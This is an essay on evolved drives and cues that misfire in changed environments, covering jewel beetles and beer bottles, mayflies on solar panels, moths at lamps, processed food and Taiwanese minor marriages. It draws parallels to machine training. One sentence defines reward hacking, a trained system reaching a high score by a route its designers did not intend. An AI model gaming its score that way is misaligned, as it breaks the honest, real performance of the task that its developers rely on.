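# When evolved drives and trained systems operate outside the conditions that shaped them: celibacy and other cases

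## What does it mean for a drive or a trained system to misfire?

Monks in several religions, including Buddhism and Christianity, vow never to have sex or father children, and many keep the vow until they die. Natural selection works through reproduction, and every one of a monk's ancestors had at least one child, so it seems odd that selection produced a brain able to choose childlessness and hold to that choice against strong desire. This is much less odd once we distinguish the result for which selection favoured a mechanism from what the mechanism does when it runs. The two went together in the conditions that shaped the mechanism, but they may not in other conditions. A mechanism misfires when it keeps running in new conditions but no longer serves the result for which it was selected.

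Machines that learn from examples can misfire in much the same way, so biologists and AI researchers have come to discuss some of the same problems. The monk may not be an example of misfiring, since some anthropologists argue that his celibacy helps his relatives reproduce. His own reasons for taking the vow are a separate question.

### Why selection installs proxies

Individuals in a population differ, and they pass some of their differences on to their offspring. When an inherited difference affects how many offspring individuals leave, the variant that produces more offspring becomes more common in the next generation, and after enough generations it may be the only one left. A trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce is an adaptation. A trait can also spread by helping relatives reproduce. For example, a trait that leads individuals to feed a sister's children can spread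 because the sister carries many of the same genes. Biologists use the term inclusive fitness for an individual's total effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

Calling a trait an adaptation is a historical claim. As Symons explained in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), it means that over many generations, individuals with the trait had more offspring than those with alternatives, and that they did so because of the trait. One individual who happens to have many children does not show that a trait is an adaptation, because fitness in this sense is the average number of offspring that a given design produces.

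Hunger and lust are drives, which are inherited motivations that push an animal towards some outcome. That outcome is food or sex, not the spread of genes. Food and sex are proxies. Animals pursue them because, in the conditions in which the drives evolved (their original environment), eating and mating went together with leaving descendants. But selection favours animals that leave descendants, so why did it not produce animals that simply want descendants, and that eat and mate as a means to that end?

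The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) treat the question formally in *Information, evolution and utility*. They model an agent with one decision to make, such as whether to take a risky chance to eat. The agent survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It sees only noisy signals of p and q, and must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, however reliable that kind of signal is. If success has a value of 1 and y is the agent's extra liking for the act of eating, the agent eats when y plus its estimate of p − q is greater than zero. Ideally, it would eat whenever the true p − q is greater than zero.

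If the agent's estimates were flawless, y should be zero, and a creature that cared only about descendants would do strictly better than one that also enjoyed its food. Once the estimates contain errors, some liking or disliking for the act itself will almost always improve on caring about the outcome alone. On this account, the pleasure of eating corrects for bad judgement, and selection set its strength by acting on a great many ancestors who enjoyed eating to different degrees. Selection can also tune a taste far more easily than it can build in knowledge. Mutation can make some individuals like carrots a little more and others a little less, and the tastes that work out best will persist. An inborn understanding of how vitamin A affects health and then births would take trial and error over a vastly larger space of possible brains. The correction need only cover what the agent fails to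 understand, so Samuelson and Swinkels see no need for a separate liking for courtship in a creature that likes sex and knows what leads to it.

Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that an animal has too few children in its lifetime to learn from them which choices bring more. In their example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has those odds reversed. An individual with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and tosses a coin if they tied. It settles on A only two times in three. An individual born with a preference for A always chooses correctly, because the preference reflects the results of many ancestors' trials. It averages 5/3 offspring, while the individual that experiments averages 14/9 (leaving aside the children of the trial itself).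 The difference compounds, and on these figures the line with the inborn preference is about twice as numerous as the other after ten generations.

An inherited preference does better than learning while the ancestors' situation lasts, but worse once it ends. Suppose the world changes and the two options swap odds. The experimenter still averages 14/9, because two times in three it finds out which option is now better. The individual born to prefer A keeps choosing A and averages 4/3.

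### Executing adaptations

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby built a general view of behaviour on this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* dates the start of the modern school of that name to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Cosmides and Tooby joined Symons at the University of California. The school's best-known slogan is that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. They run the mechanisms they inherited, whether or not those mechanisms still spread genes.

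*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that because an animal's genes are fixed at conception, the conditions it meets later cannot have influenced the selection that produced them. If the animal still behaves in ways that help it reproduce more often than chance would predict, it must have adaptations built by past selection, and present conditions must resemble past ones in the respects on which those adaptations depend. The adaptations' present advantages don't explain why they exist.

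Tooby and Cosmides were writing against colleagues who explained behaviour by showing how it maximised fitness in present circumstances. They thought this habit came from confusing the process of selection with the minds it produces. Selection looks somewhat like the pursuit of a goal, and some parts of animal minds really do pursue goals, so people assume that the "goal" of evolution is the animal's goal. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that biologists may talk of animals "trying" to maximise fitness as an aid to building models, provided everyone remembers that it is a metaphor. This seems right. The metaphor and the mechanism lead to the same predictions while present conditions match past ones. The two views disagree when conditions change, which is the only time a misfire can occur.

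Symons also criticised Robin Dunbar's proposal that all social behaviour might follow from one underlying rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear". He compared this to a chess program whose only instruction is "win", which specifies the goal but no moves. He also disliked calling maladaptive behaviour "off track", since animals have no internal fitness-maximising track to stray from.

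He did, however, draw a less confusing distinction that serves the same purpose. A trait is an adaptation because of its evolutionary history, and it is adaptive if it helps its bearers reproduce now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive today. Behavior can also be adaptive without being an adaptation. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks no doubt leave more descendants than people who do not, but they rely on abilities to see and move that evolved long before trucks existed.

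Taste is the clearest example of the difference. Human taste buds respond strongly to sugar and fat. For a forager who often ran short of calories, that response steered eating towards the scarcest thing in the diet, while leaves and nuts supplied vitamins and minerals without any special craving for them. In a rich country today, calories are cheap, and vitamins may be what a diet lacks. Yet people who live on cheeseburgers don't start to find them dull and lettuce delicious, as they would if taste buds tracked fitness. The diet changed too recently for selection to have altered the response. Symons suggested that the sugar, salt and fat in fast food may reveal more about human appetite than the cooking of hunter-gatherers does.

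### When the world moves and the rule does not

Machine training broadly resembles natural selection. Engineers start with a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. They run it on examples, score its output, and adjust the numbers to raise the score, repeating the process until the program scores well on those examples. As with selection, the score shapes the mechanism but need not appear inside it. The training examples correspond to the environment in which a species evolved. When a system meets situations that differ from those that shaped it, the change is called a distribution shift, and the new situations are out of distribution. Tooby and Cosmides's requirement that the present resemble the past is the biological equivalent of requiring that there be no such shift. The parallel is limited because engineers choose the score and can retrain the system when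 it goes wrong, whereas nobody chooses the standard by which selection works. Under a distribution shift, a system may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

In an invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, an animal follows the rule "eat what is sweet". Each sweet thing it eats adds 10 units of reproductive benefit if it is nourishing and subtracts 5 if not. In the original environment, 90% of sweet things are nourishing, so the rule yields an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 units per sweet thing. If the environment changes so that only 20% are nourishing, the average falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The animal and its rule have not changed, but the animal would now do better to leave sweet things alone, which yields 0.

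The rule breaks even when one sweet thing in three is nourishing, so conditions can worsen a good deal before abstaining becomes the better policy. A cleverer rule could have done worse in the original environment. Suppose the animal could tell nourishing sweet things from the others and ate only those. It would have gained an average of 9 units each time, against 8.5 for the crude rule. But if the extra brain tissue used 1 unit each time, the net gain would have been only 8, so selection would have favored the crude rule. After the change, the cleverer animal would still gain 1 unit each time, while an animal following the crude rule would lose 2, because it cannot make a distinction that wasn't worth making in the original environment.

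### A test for misfires

These points give a test, in the form of three questions.

1. What did selection or training favour the mechanism for?
2. Have the conditions on which it depended changed?
3. By the original standard, does the behaviour now do worse than an alternative that is available?

To call something a misfire, we must be able to say what the mechanism was for, and the answer to both of the other questions must be yes. The process that built the mechanism sets the standard, and the animal or machine need not hold it as an aim. We can therefore speak of misfires and still agree with Symons that animals never had maximising fitness as a goal.

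The question about origins applies to mechanisms, not to customs. Symons pointed out that the things that interest social scientists, such as forms of marriage, are almost never adaptations themselves, though psychological adaptations underlie them. Discussing a study of Tibetan marriage, he listed monasticism among several institutions too recent for selection to have produced adaptations to them. So it makes little sense to ask what selection favoured monastic vows for. We have to ask instead about the drives and capacities a monk uses to take and keep them. The origins of machines are better documented, but describing them needs care, because the score that engineers used and the result they hoped for can differ from the start. A system that gets a high score within its training conditions by a route its designers did not intend is reward hacking, even though its conditions have not changed.

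By Symons's modest standard, an environment is new for a species if at least one feature to which the species is adapted has moved outside its long-term range. The human environment can be new in this sense even though gravity has not changed and most human adaptations still work as they always did. A self-defeating urge does not always point to such a change, because inner conflict can be part of a design that works. People who can leave cashews in the pantry find them hard to resist in a bowl on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that a stronger pull from food within reach would have been useful long before modern abundance. An animal that has seen years of plenty may wrongly conclude that it can safely pass up a meal, when famine may still come next year, and the urge overrides that conclusion.

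The comparison with an alternative is the easiest part to skip. If half of all sweet things nourish, the rule in the invented example is worth an average of 2.5 each time. That is far below 8.5 but better than abstaining, and whether the rule misfires depends on whether the animal can tell which sweet things nourish. Animals may even do better in a new environment than in the old one. Symons reported John Tooby's remark that people cannot have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, as there are many more of them than before. The comparison must also use inclusive fitness, which counts help to relatives and so could change the answer for a man with no children.

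The test can be applied to real data on tobacco. Symons drew on Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and wealthier men tended to have more success in obtaining wives. The drugs were new, and abstaining was plainly an option. The purpose of the mechanism is less certain, because "the brain's system of reward" has many functions. The evidence on reproduction is also correlational, so poverty might lead men to smoke as well as the other way round. Even so,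 the case for a misfire is strong, and few human cases will have better evidence on all three questions.

### Misfires that people value

A mechanism misfires, in the sense used here, when what it does now doesn't match what selection or training favoured it for. The word implies no criticism, as it would in ordinary speech. Dawkins (2011) stressed this in *Extract 11*, a passage from his book *The God Delusion*. Selection, he wrote, favours rules of thumb. A bird that drops food into any gaping red mouth in its nest will normally feed its own young, but it will also feed a cuckoo. (Dawkins uses "misfire" a little more widely than the test allows, since cuckoos may well have been part of the environment that shaped the bird.) Similarly, a couple may know that the woman is on the pill and understand Darwin's theory, yet this knowledge doesn't reduce their desire.

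Dawkins suggested that kindness to strangers has the same explanation. Early humans lived in small bands, where most companions were relatives or people they would meet again who could return a favour. A general urge to help anyone in distress would have worked well enough there for those who had it. In a city, most of the people one passes are neither kin nor likely to reappear, but the urge persists. He called such misfirings "blessed, precious mistakes" and counted adopting a child among them.

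This historical account is a suggestion, and the test shows where it is weakest. It depends on a picture of life in early bands, and it assumes that kindness to strangers now leaves people with fewer descendants. That is not obvious, because a reputation for generosity may still be an advantage in a city. But his point about value does not depend on the history. If someone learned for certain that their compassion was a misfire, that alone would give them no reason to want less of it.

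A behavior isn't good just because it goes with reproductive success, either. Symons discussed figures by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on the Yanomamö of the Amazon, among whom men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. If the figures are right, killing went with reproductive success in that society.

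## How do inherited responses go wrong when their cues change?

Animals can rarely perceive directly whether something will help them survive or reproduce. They respond instead to detectable proxies, which biologists call cues. A female mayfly, for example, has to lay her eggs in water, and she finds it by the way light reflects from a surface. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term evolutionary trap for cases in which a cue is no longer followed by its usual outcome, so an animal that relies on it makes a bad decision.

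*How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) sets two requirements for proving that a trap exists. Researchers must show that animals prefer the worse option, or at least fail to prefer the better one, and that animals taking the worse option survive or reproduce less well than those that choose something else. A trap therefore requires a better option that the animals pass up, so a population that shrinks because every option has deteriorated is not in one. The third question of the misfire test covers the same requirement.

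### When to accept an uncertain object

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding on unreliable evidence, and it shows what a good cue-based rule looks like. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, give the standard result, which they credit to Egan, for an animal deciding whether to flee. The same result, turned round, covers an animal deciding whether to accept a mate, a meal or a nest site. The animal should accept when

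P(cue | good) / P(cue | bad) > [P(bad) × cost] / [P(good) × benefit]

The left side is the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more often good objects show this cue than bad ones do. The right side is the threshold the evidence must exceed. It rises when bad objects are common or mistakes are harmful, and falls when good objects are common or valuable. The formula follows from requiring that accepting an object be beneficial on average. The chance that an object showing the cue is good, times the benefit, must exceed the chance that it is bad, times the harm. Bayes' rule then splits each of those chances into how common such objects are and how often they show the cue.

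In an invented example, 20 of every 100 surfaces a mayfly meets are water. Laying on water gains her 10 units of reproductive benefit compared with flying on, and laying anywhere else loses her 5. Laying is therefore worthwhile on average when the evidence ratio exceeds (0.8 × 5) / (0.2 × 10) = 2. If 60% of water surfaces and 20% of other surfaces have a certain shine, the evidence ratio for that shine is 60 / 20 = 3, so she should lay wherever she meets it. Of the 28 shiny surfaces, 12 are water and 16 are not. She is wrong more often than right, but she still gains an average of (12 × 10 − 16 × 5) / 28, or about 1.4 units per shiny surface.

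The level of shine at which the mayfly responds reflects how common water was and how harmful mistakes were in the original environment, though she calculates neither.

The rule also explains why some errors are much more common than others. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, the biologist Darryl Gwynne said that male animals often try to mate with the wrong thing, but that he had never heard of a female doing so. Sperm takes little energy to make, so a male loses little by a mistake and his threshold for responding is low. A National Geographic (2013) article on work by Robertson, Rehage and Sih makes a similar point about cues so important that rejecting them could be disastrous. An animal is less likely to reject a trap that resembles one of these cues.

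### Two failures that look alike

The invented mayfly's rule can fail in two separate ways.

The cue may start to appear on bad objects. Suppose people build roads and glasshouses until 40% of non-water surfaces have the same shine. The evidence ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, below the threshold of 2. She keeps laying eggs on shiny surfaces and now loses about 0.9 units on each.

The cue may also stay equally informative while the odds or the losses from mistakes change. Suppose farmers drain half the ponds, leaving 10 water surfaces in every 100. The evidence ratio is still 3, but the threshold should now be (0.9 × 5) / (0.1 × 10) = 4.5. She keeps the old threshold of 2 and loses 1.25 units per shiny surface on average. If the ponds remained but a mistake lost her 10 units instead of 5, the threshold should be 4, and she would again accept surfaces she should reject.

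A mayfly laying eggs on a road looks the same in each case, but different changes would help her. When the odds have moved, she could do well again by accepting only a stronger shine. When bad objects have acquired the cue, a stricter standard helps only if real water is shinier than the imitations. If the imitations are shinier, the choosiest mayflies will do worst.

Real changes to a habitat often combine the two failures. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, modelled what happens to populations when existing habitat deteriorates and when people add new, deceptive habitat. Deterioration was more likely to lead to extinction, which makes sense because a good place that turns bad without looking different adds a trap and removes a refuge. In their model, there was also considerable scope for rapid evolution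 to rescue a population.

Outdated thresholds can also kill animals by making them too cautious. Trimmer and colleagues simulated prey that meet harmless newcomers, such as tourists, which look somewhat like predators. The prey still flee at the threshold that was best before the newcomers arrived. They run away too often, eat too little and use up their reserves, and hunger then forces them to feed when real predators are about. Predators therefore kill more of them, although no animal in the model starves. The harm can be particularly large if safe and dangerous animals rarely looked alike in the past, so that appearance used to be an excellent cue.

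### Beetles, mayflies and turtles

The best-known trap comes from the roadsides of Western Australia. Male jewel beetles there fly in search of females, which are flightless, larger than the males, golden brown and dimpled. In 1981 Gwynne and a colleague, David Rentz, found males trying to mate with discarded stubbies, squat beer bottles that were also brown and had rows of small bumps near the base. The researchers then set out four stubbies on open ground. Within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted the bottles in all, according to the passages quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). None left until the researchers pulled it off, and one stayed while ants bit its genitals.

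Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from the bumps set off the mating response. This is a two-page note about a handful of bottles. It offers good evidence that males respond to the wrong object, but it did not count the offspring they lost. Robertson and Blumstein add that the males ignored fertile females nearby, and that they went back to mating with females after the manufacturer removed the bumps. (The popular story that brewers did this for the beetles' sake seems to be a rumour.)

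Biologists have tested the mayfly's problem much more thoroughly. Light reflected from water is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and many aquatic insects use this to find water. A guide to mismatch research published by ProSocial World treats the work of Horváth and colleagues on solar panels as a model case. The researchers measured the polarised reflections of panels and water, and gave several species of insect a choice between them. The panels polarised light more strongly, and the insects preferred them and laid their eggs there, where the eggs die. Dividing the panels with white, non-polarising borders made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

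Other experiments have varied the cue directly. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes a field test of three black surfaces. Mayflies landed most often on smooth plastic, which strongly polarises reflected light, and less often on a textured coating under glass. They almost entirely ignored the same coating without glass, which polarises light weakly. Many that landed were females carrying eggs.

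Two cues can also combine to do harm. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015) reports observations at a bridge over the Danube in 2012 and 2013. Females of this species fly upstream above the river before they lay their eggs. The bridge interrupts the polarised signal from the water, its lamps draw the insects up, and the asphalt under the lamps polarises light much as a river does. The females laid in huge numbers on the road. Robertson and Blumstein describe a remedy that uses lamps at the foot of the bridge and leaves the insects' response unchanged. The lamps keep mayflies near the water, where they lay successfully.

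Sea turtle hatchlings find the sea by moving towards light reflected from its surface. On a beach with houses behind it, they may head for the lamps instead. Robertson and Blumstein list predators, exhaustion and drying out among the causes of death for these hatchlings. Selection against the response must be very strong on such beaches, but shielding the lights is quicker, and according to ProSocial World's guide, a population may die out before it evolves a better response.

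### Insects at lamps

Moths circling a lamp seem to fit the same pattern. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that insects near a lamp mostly fly at right angles to it and tilt their backs towards it. The researchers filmed insects in three dimensions, in the laboratory and at field sites in Costa Rica. People had long said that the light attracts moths, and one popular theory was that insects steer by the moon and mistake a lamp for it.

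For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest thing around them, even at night. A reflex that turns an insect's back to the brightest region therefore keeps it upright. Beside a lamp, the same reflex rolls the insect sideways, and its wings then push it into orbit around the lamp. If it flies over the lamp, it turns upside down and crashes.

Fabian and colleagues tested this account by lighting a white sheet on the ground, and insects flying above it flipped over and fell. When they stretched the sheet overhead and lit it from below, so that it resembled a sky, insects flew underneath normally. They also switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect steering by a lamp as if it were the moon should keep the light on the same side of its body, but in 25 of 37 successful trials the insect reversed its direction of orbit. Simulated insects with only the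 tilting reflex reproduced the orbits, stalls and crashes.

Fruit flies, however, were unaffected, as were oleander hawkmoths in the laboratory, though field lamps do catch these moths. The experiments also don't show what, if anything, brings insects to a lamp from far away. The paper cites an older study in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it.

An insect's response to a lamp is a misfire, but it is not clearly a trap by Robertson and Blumstein's standard. The insect's reflex for staying upright is receiving the wrong input, so the insect isn't choosing the lamp over something better. The example is a useful warning because people watched this behaviour nightly for a very long time and described it as a preference.

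### Why hosts feed cuckoos

Dawkins's example of a bird feeding a cuckoo, from the previous section, is open to doubt because cuckoos may have been part of the environment that shaped the bird. Research on reed warblers, small marshland birds that often raise cuckoos, clarifies both this doubt and the mechanism behind the feeding.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, asked why warblers work so hard to feed one cuckoo chick. They put a single blackbird or thrush chick, about as big as a young cuckoo, into a warbler's nest. The parents brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but when a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls, they fed it as fast as they would a cuckoo. The parents respond to the cuckoo chick's calls, which are so rapid that they sound like a whole nest of hungry warblers.

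Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) used the same reasoning as the acceptance rule to explain why warblers don't throw out the cuckoo's egg. Cuckoo eggs resemble warbler eggs, and a warbler that tries to remove the odd one sometimes removes its own. Davies and colleagues estimated that rejection benefits warblers only when the share of nests with cuckoo eggs exceeds a threshold somewhere between about 20% and 40%. The usual rate at British sites was around 6%, so accepting an odd-looking egg is normally the better choice. Warblers reject more readily after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, when an odd egg is more likely to be a cuckoo's.

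A warbler feeding a cuckoo may still be following a good rule for rejecting eggs. The rule has a known error rate, but a stricter one would make the warbler lose more of its own eggs than it saved, so a bad outcome in one nest doesn't show that the rule is bad on average.

### Supernormal stimuli

Solar panels drew more insects than water did. A stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called supernormal, and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made such results famous. His book *The Study of Instinct* (1951) describes how an oystercatcher, a shorebird that normally lays about three eggs, preferred a clutch of five to one of three and tried to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, though it looks nothing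 like a gull.

Some of these experiments were rougher than textbooks imply. In one of Tinbergen's gull experiments, chicks pecked most at a black spot. He then corrected the figures for red because the chicks had seen the red model more often and had grown used to it, as Ten Cate and colleagues describe in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). When they repeated the test with equal exposure, chicks pecked most at red.

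The acceptance rule suggests why a response can be strongest to something that never occurs in nature. Suppose the sizes of good and bad objects follow bell curves with averages of 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The evidence ratio at size x is then e^(2x − 2). It is about 7 at size 2, the average for good objects. At size 4, which is larger than about 98% of good objects, it is about 400, and at size 6 it is over 20,000. An animal whose response grows with the evidence will respond most to objects bigger than any it is likely to meet. Selection never penalised this, because objects of size 6 didn't exist. A rule that favours bigger objects is also simpler to build than one that does so only up to size 4.5.

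The explanation covers only cues for which the unsuitable objects all lie on one side of the suitable ones. If a female can be too large as well as too small, because larger females belong to another species, then an intermediate size is the best evidence of a suitable mate and should draw the strongest response. The explanation also requires someone to produce the exaggerated object. Brewers and solar panel manufacturers did so by accident, and engineers do something similar on purpose when they search for adversarial inputs that fool a neural network.

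### Appetite and processed food

Biologists mostly use "trap" for other species and "mismatch" for humans, as *Evolution of the polycrisis* points out, but the idea is much the same. Evolutionary mismatch is the broader term, covering any trait that suited past conditions but does harm in present ones. Food is the standard human example. Feeding trials support the view that modern food leads people to overeat, but they suggest that the usual explanation, an inherited strong liking for sugar and fat, is incomplete.

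Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. They received two weeks of ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks of minimally processed food, in random order. Both menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed menu. They gained 0.9 kg during those two weeks and lost 0.9 kg during the two weeks of minimally processed food.

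Since both menus offered equal sugar and fat, a craving for either cannot easily explain the difference. Participants also did not rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant. However, they ate those meals faster, and the solid food in them contained more calories per gram because the researchers had supplied much of the fibre in drinks. Fazzino and colleagues (2023) later analysed individual meals from this trial and a related one. People ate more calories when they ate quickly, or when the meal was energy-dense or contained certain combinations, such as fat with sugar or salt.

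This may mean that the rule for stopping a meal fails, as well as the rule for starting one. A meal has to end before the food is digested, so the body needs earlier cues for when to stop. The bulk of the food and the time spent chewing would have worked well enough when most food was fibrous, but soft, dense food supplies many more calories before those cues arrive. The trial didn't test this hypothesis about what the cues were for.

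There is also some evidence of a supernormal stimulus. In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) had hungry people bid money for snacks. People bid more for snacks that combined fat with carbohydrate than for equally liked snacks with the same calories that contained mainly one of the two. Few natural foods apart from milk contain a lot of both.

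Two trials published in 2025 qualify the earlier findings. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken and colleagues supplied 55 overweight adults in England with each kind of diet for eight weeks at home. This time both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one. So processing alone does not always make people gain weight, and much depends on which ultra-processed foods they eat.

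In *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health*, Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men an ultra-processed diet and a comparison diet with the same calories, each for three weeks. The men gained about 1 kg more fat on the ultra-processed diet, and levels of a hormone involved in producing sperm fell. The hormone result is more relevant to the misfire test than body weight is, but a change over three weeks is still only distant evidence about how many children the men will have.

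The experiments on how food affects intake are far better than any on jewel beetles, but the evidence that what people eat as a result lowers reproduction is weaker than it is for mayflies, whose eggs die when laid on solar panels. Heart disease mostly strikes after people have had their children, and contraception now influences family size more than diet does. Modern food clearly produces a mismatch in the sense that it harms health. Our appetite for it probably also lowers inclusive fitness, which is the stricter test of a mismatch, but this is unproven.

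### Growing up together

Researchers do have data on births for incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more likely to be ill or die, so selection should favour some way of avoiding incest. But people can't perceive genes. The Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop no sexual interest in each other. In the original environment, most children raised together would have been siblings or other close kin, so early companionship would have been a good cue to kinship. If Westermarck was right, the response should also appear between unrelated children raised together.

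Taiwan provided a test because, until well into the twentieth century, many families there adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son, and married the two as adults. Anthropologists call this a minor marriage, whereas in a major marriage the bride arrived as an adult. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf spent decades studying the household registers that Japanese colonial officials had kept, and *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995) draws on the histories of some 14,000 women. Couples in minor marriages divorced more often than those in major marriages, and in earlier work Wolf put their fertility about 30% lower. Many of them resisted the match at first. One father told Wolf that he had stood outside the bedroom with a stick to stop the newlyweds from running away.

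Critics pointed out that adopted girls often had hard lives, and that poor treatment, poor health or the low standing of minor marriages might explain why these marriages produced fewer children. Wolf answered that adopted girls who married into another family had about as many children as other women, when they should have had fewer if adoption itself were the cause. Among minor marriages, the effect was also strongest when the girl had arrived before the age of about three, and much weaker when she came later. It is hard to see why a marriage's low standing would depend on whether the bride had arrived at one or at six.

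These comparisons make Wolf's case strong, though families did not choose the age of adoption at random, and registers record births and divorces but not desire. The response makes sex between childhood companions less likely but does not rule it out, since most of these couples had children.

The other famous evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that once raised children in small mixed groups that ate, bathed and slept together. Shepher (1971), in *Mate Selection among Second Generation Kibbutz Adolescents and Adults*, looked at 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

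Those figures need a baseline. Each child's group contained only a few children of the opposite sex, all of about the same age, while women tended to marry somewhat older men. At eighteen nearly everyone left for military service and met many other people. Chance alone would therefore produce few marriages within a group, and we can't tell from the raw count how many fewer there were than chance would predict.

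Later researchers asked about feelings instead. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people raised on kibbutzim. Many recalled being attracted to members of their group, and hardly any reported disgust. Shor and Simchai argued that the group's closeness discouraged relationships within it. Lieberman and Lobel (2012), in *Kinship on the Kibbutz*, surveyed people raised in the same system. The longer two of them had lived together as children, the more averse they were to the idea of sex with each other and the more willing they were to do each other favours, as one would expect if the same cue led them to treat each other as kin. The two results can be reconciled if the aversion varies in degree, as Wolf's data on births suggest, but the kibbutz evidence is weaker than Wolf's.

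Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) found in *The architecture of human kin detection* that ordinary siblings recognize each other by more than one cue. An older child usually sees its mother caring for the new baby, and among those who had, the number of years the siblings lived together made little difference to sexual aversion. Younger siblings cannot have seen the older one as a newborn, and for them the years of living together did predict aversion. Girls adopted into Taiwanese families would have triggered the shared-childhood cue especially easily.

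Minor marriage is probably the best human example of a misfire so far. The cue for kinship was present between people who were not kin, and the couples had measurably fewer children than couples who married in the ordinary way, which they could have done instead. On a kibbutz, the same mechanism also responded to non-kin as if they were kin, but this probably did no harm because there were plenty of other people to marry. Such an error counts as a misfire only if it leaves the individual worse off.

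### Are these stories too easy to invent?

Almost any unwelcome human habit can be explained this way, by imagining a past in which it was useful and blaming the difference between that past and the present. Laland and Brown (2006) made a more specific objection in *Niche construction, human behavior, and the adaptive-lag hypothesis*. The adaptive-lag hypothesis holds that human minds are still adapted to a past environment and lag behind the present one. Laland and Brown argued that this lag is much smaller than evolutionary psychologists suppose.

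Their main reason was that humans build their own surroundings, mostly to suit themselves. Someone in a heated house in Norway lives at a temperature that a tropical ape is well adapted to. Human genes have also kept changing. Adults in some populations evolved the ability to digest milk after their ancestors began to keep cattle. Like Tooby, they also cited the growth in human numbers.

This is a good argument against assuming mismatch by default, but it doesn't show whether any particular case is real. It also leaves out the fact that people build environments to satisfy their drives, and those drives are proxies. A heated house serves both comfort and survival, but a bakery serves appetite better than it serves health. When people follow a proxy closely enough in what they build, they can create the conditions for a misfire.

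ProSocial World's guide argues that calling mismatch explanations "just-so stories" only means that they are untested, and that every hypothesis starts out that way. That is fair, but an untested hypothesis is still a guess until evidence supports it. According to the guide, researchers should identify the population and the trait, show that the trait existed in the old environment and does harm in the new one, and identify the mechanism that links the trait to the harm. A claim that the trait was once an adaptation needs further evidence that it used to promote reproduction.

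The animal cases are strongest on mechanism, because experimenters can change the cue and leave everything else alone. Horváth's group put white borders on solar panels, and the insects stopped coming. Fabian's group moved a lit sheet from the ground to overhead, and the insects stopped crashing. A researcher who understands a cue should also be able to build a trap that uses it. Robertson (2017) reviewed attempts to trap pests and invasive species this way and found that such traps work and can be highly specific to the target species.

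Researchers who study humans can seldom experiment in this way, so they rely more on ruling out other explanations. Wolf's comparison by age of adoption did this, because ill treatment and early companionship predict different patterns. ProSocial World's guide gives another example, a seven-month famine in the Netherlands near the end of the Second World War. Many pregnant women went hungry, and decades later their children had unusually high rates of diet-related diseases. The famine might have damaged the children before birth, or their bodies might have prepared, in the normal way, for a lifetime of scarcity that never came. Only the second explanation is a mismatch, and only it predicts that the same children would have done comparatively well had food stayed scarce.

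Published studies often fall short of these standards, even studies of other animals. Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers connected with evolutionary or ecological traps. Only 43 of them covered species whose conservation status had been assessed and also contained clear evidence of a preference and its effect on survival or reproduction. For most human examples, from phobias to social media, no one has measured the effect on reproduction.

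## Does contraception show that humans have escaped natural selection?

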